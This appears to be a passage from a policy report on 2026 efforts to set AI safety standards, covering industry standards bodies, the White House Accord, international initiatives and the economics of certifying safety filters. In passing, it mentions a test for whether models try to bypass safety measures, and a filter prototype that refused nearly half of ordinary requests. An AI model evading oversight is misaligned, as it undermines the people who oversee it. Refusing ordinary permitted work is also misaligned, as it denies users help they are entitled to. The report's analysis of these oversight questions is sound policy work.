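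A large buyer can persuade companies to get certified without a law. If a hospital network or a government department brings new business worth 8, the first company to get certified earns 3 instead of losing 5. If both get certified, they share the business and earn 6 each. The new business has to be worth more than 5 to persuade the first company, so one small customer with high standards would not be enough.

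Real labs differ more than Alder and Birch do. A company with an unusually accurate filter might want a strict pass mark, because it would lose few users and its rivals would have to spend more to catch up. But strictness can make a model less useful: the prototype in Anthropic's bounty programme refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. Without data on how many customers leave because of blocked requests, a committee can't tell how large a fine or contract would change a lab's mind.

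### From a federal watchdog to a club of three

The most ambitious attempt of 2026 was a July proposal by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body for the most capable models, based on FINRA, the organisation through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. Labs would submit new models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

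The tests in this plan would include one of how well models withstand attempts to get round their guardrails, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* describes a check on whether the models themselves try to bypass safety measures. Only the first could lead to a standard for filters, because it would test a safety layer, while the second would test the model's own conduct. Independent experts would help design new tests, and the body would update its benchmarks regularly.

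The compulsory stage would remove the disadvantage of going first, because every lab that wanted to sell in the United States would face the same test. The disadvantage would remain in the voluntary stage. OpenAI released Astra two months after Sol, so a lab that waited 30 days while its rivals didn't would lose half the time between two such releases. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, so all the labs would share the delay.

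The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft failed to win enough support within the administration. Both explanations may be true. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

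The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had begun talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

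An aggregator's claim that the body has already launched appears to be wrong. The September reports describe a plan with a tentative name and no chief executive, and there seem to be no later reports of a launch as of early December.

### What would the Standards Authority do?

李 lists four planned functions for the Authority: supporting outside tests of models before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, working out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. Accreditation would help with the shortage of qualified testers, but an accredited auditor would still need an error limit to judge a filter against. The Authority would also set benchmarks to decide which models need assessment. These would measure a model's capability rather than the strength of its filter, and a very capable model can have a weak filter.

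The planners haven't agreed on whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI already tests some frontier models, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources for increasingly complex work and want to add their own tests. The two bodies could easily duplicate each other's work. One sensible way to divide it would be for the Authority to write the method and for CAISI to run the tests and keep the test items secret. The labs then wouldn't have access to the test items, but CAISI would need enough staff to keep up with their releases.

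Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already founded the Frontier Model Forum, whose aims also include safety and industry standards. The planners intend the Authority to have more power than the Forum to put standards into practice, and perhaps a direct role in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would help, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions in response to public worry. An early test of that suspicion would be whether the Authority publishes a result that embarrasses one of its founders.

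The comparison with FINRA makes the current plan look stronger than it is. FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and most American brokers have to join it. The Authority would have no government supervisor, and its founders haven't settled who must join or what happens to a member that breaks the rules, so a lab that failed a strict test could presumably leave.

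### When rivals write the rules

US competition law restricts agreements between rivals that limit output or shut out other firms, so the legal risk to labs depends on what they agree to. If Alder and Birch adopt the same test method and each publishes its own error rates, customers can compare products more easily, which should increase competition. A shared pass mark is riskier because a firm that fails it may lose its market. An agreement to delay new models would be the riskiest, even with good safety reasons, because it directly restricts what customers can buy.

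Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his complaint that the dispute is over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez is a competitor, and no court has ruled on the plan. But his accusation shows why the loss of federal oversight matters, since a company that follows a government test is on firmer legal ground than one that agrees on a test with its two largest rivals.

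Large labs could also set requirements that they can afford and smaller firms can't. If a full test cost $500,000 per release, a company with four releases a year would pay $2 million. That would be 0.02% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion and 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million. Companies that publish their models' weights could not comply with a standard that required a permanent output classifier, because users can remove the classifier.

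Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* suggests that this avoids the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to hold back smaller ones. But the exemption addresses only part of the charge, because a start-up whose model crossed the threshold would come under rules that its larger rivals had written while it was exempt.

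The Authority's planners face the same difficulty. They don't expect to assess Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, though the standards could apply later if those developers' models became capable enough. Including them would draw complaints about barriers to entry, but leaving them out exempts the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. A committee could lower the barriers by charging for tests in proportion to revenue. The exemption is harder to fix, because a certificate could cover only the filters on a company's own servers.

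### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and has four layers, as National Law Review sets out:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
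2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and detection mechanisms are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord doesn't specify what an auditor must test, how to test it, or what qualifications the auditor needs, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. The phrase "as intended" also lets the company decide what it intended, so an auditor would again judge Alder by Alder's own rules.

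On 3 December the signatories met officials from the administration's AI task force and accepted some dates. Reuters' report in The Standard quotes the White House statement, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes more of it.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
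| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls that monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

None of these commitments specifies a property to measure, a test method or an error limit, so the "minimum internal standards" look like process requirements. "Internal" also suggests that each company will write its own, so there could be six different minimums. The planned technical controls will presumably need some tests, and a company could choose to include a detection rate, but the quoted text doesn't require it to publish that rate or meet a shared one.

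The deadlines are also tight. Each company is supposed to hire an auditor up to a month before its minimum standards are due, and the board committee's review has the same deadline as the standards, so the first reviews can check little more than whether the right teams and documents are in place. Common technical standards might come later, because the Accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices.

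### Can self-regulation work?

Defenders of the Accord value its flexibility. National Law Review points out that the labs have technical knowledge that regulators may lack, and that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. A requirement to have effective controls and let outsiders test them may last longer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that labs can choose a specialised auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It adds that audits could help courts tell negligence from a genuine accident.

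The Cato Institute also thinks public promises could have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against a company that breaks them. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps to lead the White House task force, so the idea isn't far-fetched. But the FTC could more easily prove that a company had broken a precise promise than a vague one. Lawyers could argue for years about whether Alder had kept a promise of "robust controls", whereas a laboratory could check in a few weeks whether it had kept a promise to miss fewer than 1% of requests on a named test. Measured limits would make self-regulation more credible, which may also be why companies hesitate to offer them.

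Critics doubt that companies will police themselves against their own commercial interests. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it, according to Stan. National Law Review, though sympathetic to the Accord, notes that breaking it carries no direct legal penalty and that an evaluator chosen and paid by the company is less independent than one appointed by a public body. A board committee may also face pressure to release a model on time.

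The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. Critics worry most about companies that ignore inconvenient findings. The Cato Institute worries about officials with too much discretion, because the Accord doesn't say what sanctions the government may use or when. Cato cites the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models as a warning. A published error limit would help with both risks by preventing companies from redefining failure after the test and officials from inventing new reasons to punish a company that had passed.

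A limit on the miss rate would not freeze the technology, despite the fears of those who defend flexible standards. A developer required to miss fewer than 1% of certain requests could still use a probe, a language model or a method not yet invented. A rule that prescribed a particular kind of classifier would be far more restrictive. The need for flexibility is therefore a good reason to let companies choose their safeguards, but it only weakly supports letting them set their own pass marks.

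### Different governments, different limits

A filter may not be able to meet two countries' standards with one cut-off. Suppose one country requires a false alarm rate below 0.1% and another requires a miss rate below 0.5%, and Alder's filter can meet either limit but not both at the same cut-off. Alder would have to use a different cut-off in each country and certify both. If the countries also disagreed about what counts as harmful, it might need two filters.

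Rules have started to diverge within the United States, where states have passed their own laws but Congress has not passed the bills before it, as Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Abroad, China wants a global AI organisation open to all countries, whereas Hassabis wants the United States to take the lead. According to ITPro, foreign companies would probably have little reason to accept American approval, apart from access to the American market.

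The Paris call for AI safety and security is an attempt at wider agreement. Its backers are six governments (Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and, despite its chief's complaint about a cartel, Cohere. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to allow some independent tests. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the agreement.

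Australia plans to go further and legislate. On 10 November its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- report incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The penalties could change the choice in the payoff table if they are large enough to matter to a global company. The announcement gives no start date or thresholds for deciding which companies the duties would cover. A duty to manage risks could also become another process requirement unless the updated standards contain error limits.

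The table compares the main initiatives.

| Initiative | Who takes part | Legal force | Error limit for a safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's proposal | Frontier labs, with federal oversight | Voluntary, then compulsory for release in the US | None; tests still to be written |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Membership and enforcement undecided | None announced |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Voluntary | None |
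| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies | Enforcement unclear | None reported; common standards promised |
| Australia's plan | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | Planned law with penalties | None announced |

Smaller countries could have more influence together. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and EU members open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release tests and independent audits. In the payoff table, several buyers each worth 2 would become one worth more than 5. The countries would first have to agree on the tests, and any member might be tempted to let a popular chatbot in early.

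Countries could use the same tests even if some of their limits differ. The Australian parliamentary committee suggests that labs training abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If one institute measured a filter's error rates at several cut-offs, each government could compare the results with its own limits. Alder would pay for one test instead of ten if the governments accepted the same harm policy for the test items.

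### Who could write and update the standard?

NIST has experimented with writing early public drafts of AI standards. It asks anyone interested for comments, prepares a rough text and passes it to a private standards body, which can revise it through its usual process. For filters, such a draft could define the two error rates, the sampling procedure and the format for results before the labs' representatives began negotiating. A small company that couldn't send an engineer to two years of meetings could still send comments. If NIST published the comments, readers could see who had objected to a number and why. But an early draft wouldn't give any lab a reason to be the first to adopt a strict pass mark, and a committee could still remove the pass mark from the text.

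A standing audit standards board could keep the text up to date by changing parts of the requirements whenever the evidence changed, rather than waiting years for a new edition, much as accounting boards amend their rules between major revisions. The definitions of a miss and a false alarm would rarely need to change, while the attack methods might need an update every quarter. The board could add new attacks at once but give companies, say, 90 days to adapt to a stricter error limit. It would need members who understand current attacks and have no financial stake in the result, and the talks about the Authority show how few such people there are. An elected government could set the limit on acceptable harm and leave the board to maintain the test.

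Government test bodies could solve more of the problems at once. CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute could keep test items secret, test several labs' filters under the same conditions and publish only the error rates. Attackers would learn little, rivals wouldn't have to show each other their data, and the labs wouldn't have to agree on a test among themselves. An institute that had seen results from five labs could also tell a committee whether Alder's claim about the 0.1% limit was true.

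These bodies depend on budgets, political support and usually the labs' consent. Hassabis expected that a body would need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to attract first-rate staff and pay for large-scale tests. A compulsory fee could provide the money and prevent a lab from withdrawing its share after a bad result, but imposing one would require a law. Filter tests need less computing power than a full assessment of a frontier model, so an institute with a modest budget could start with them.
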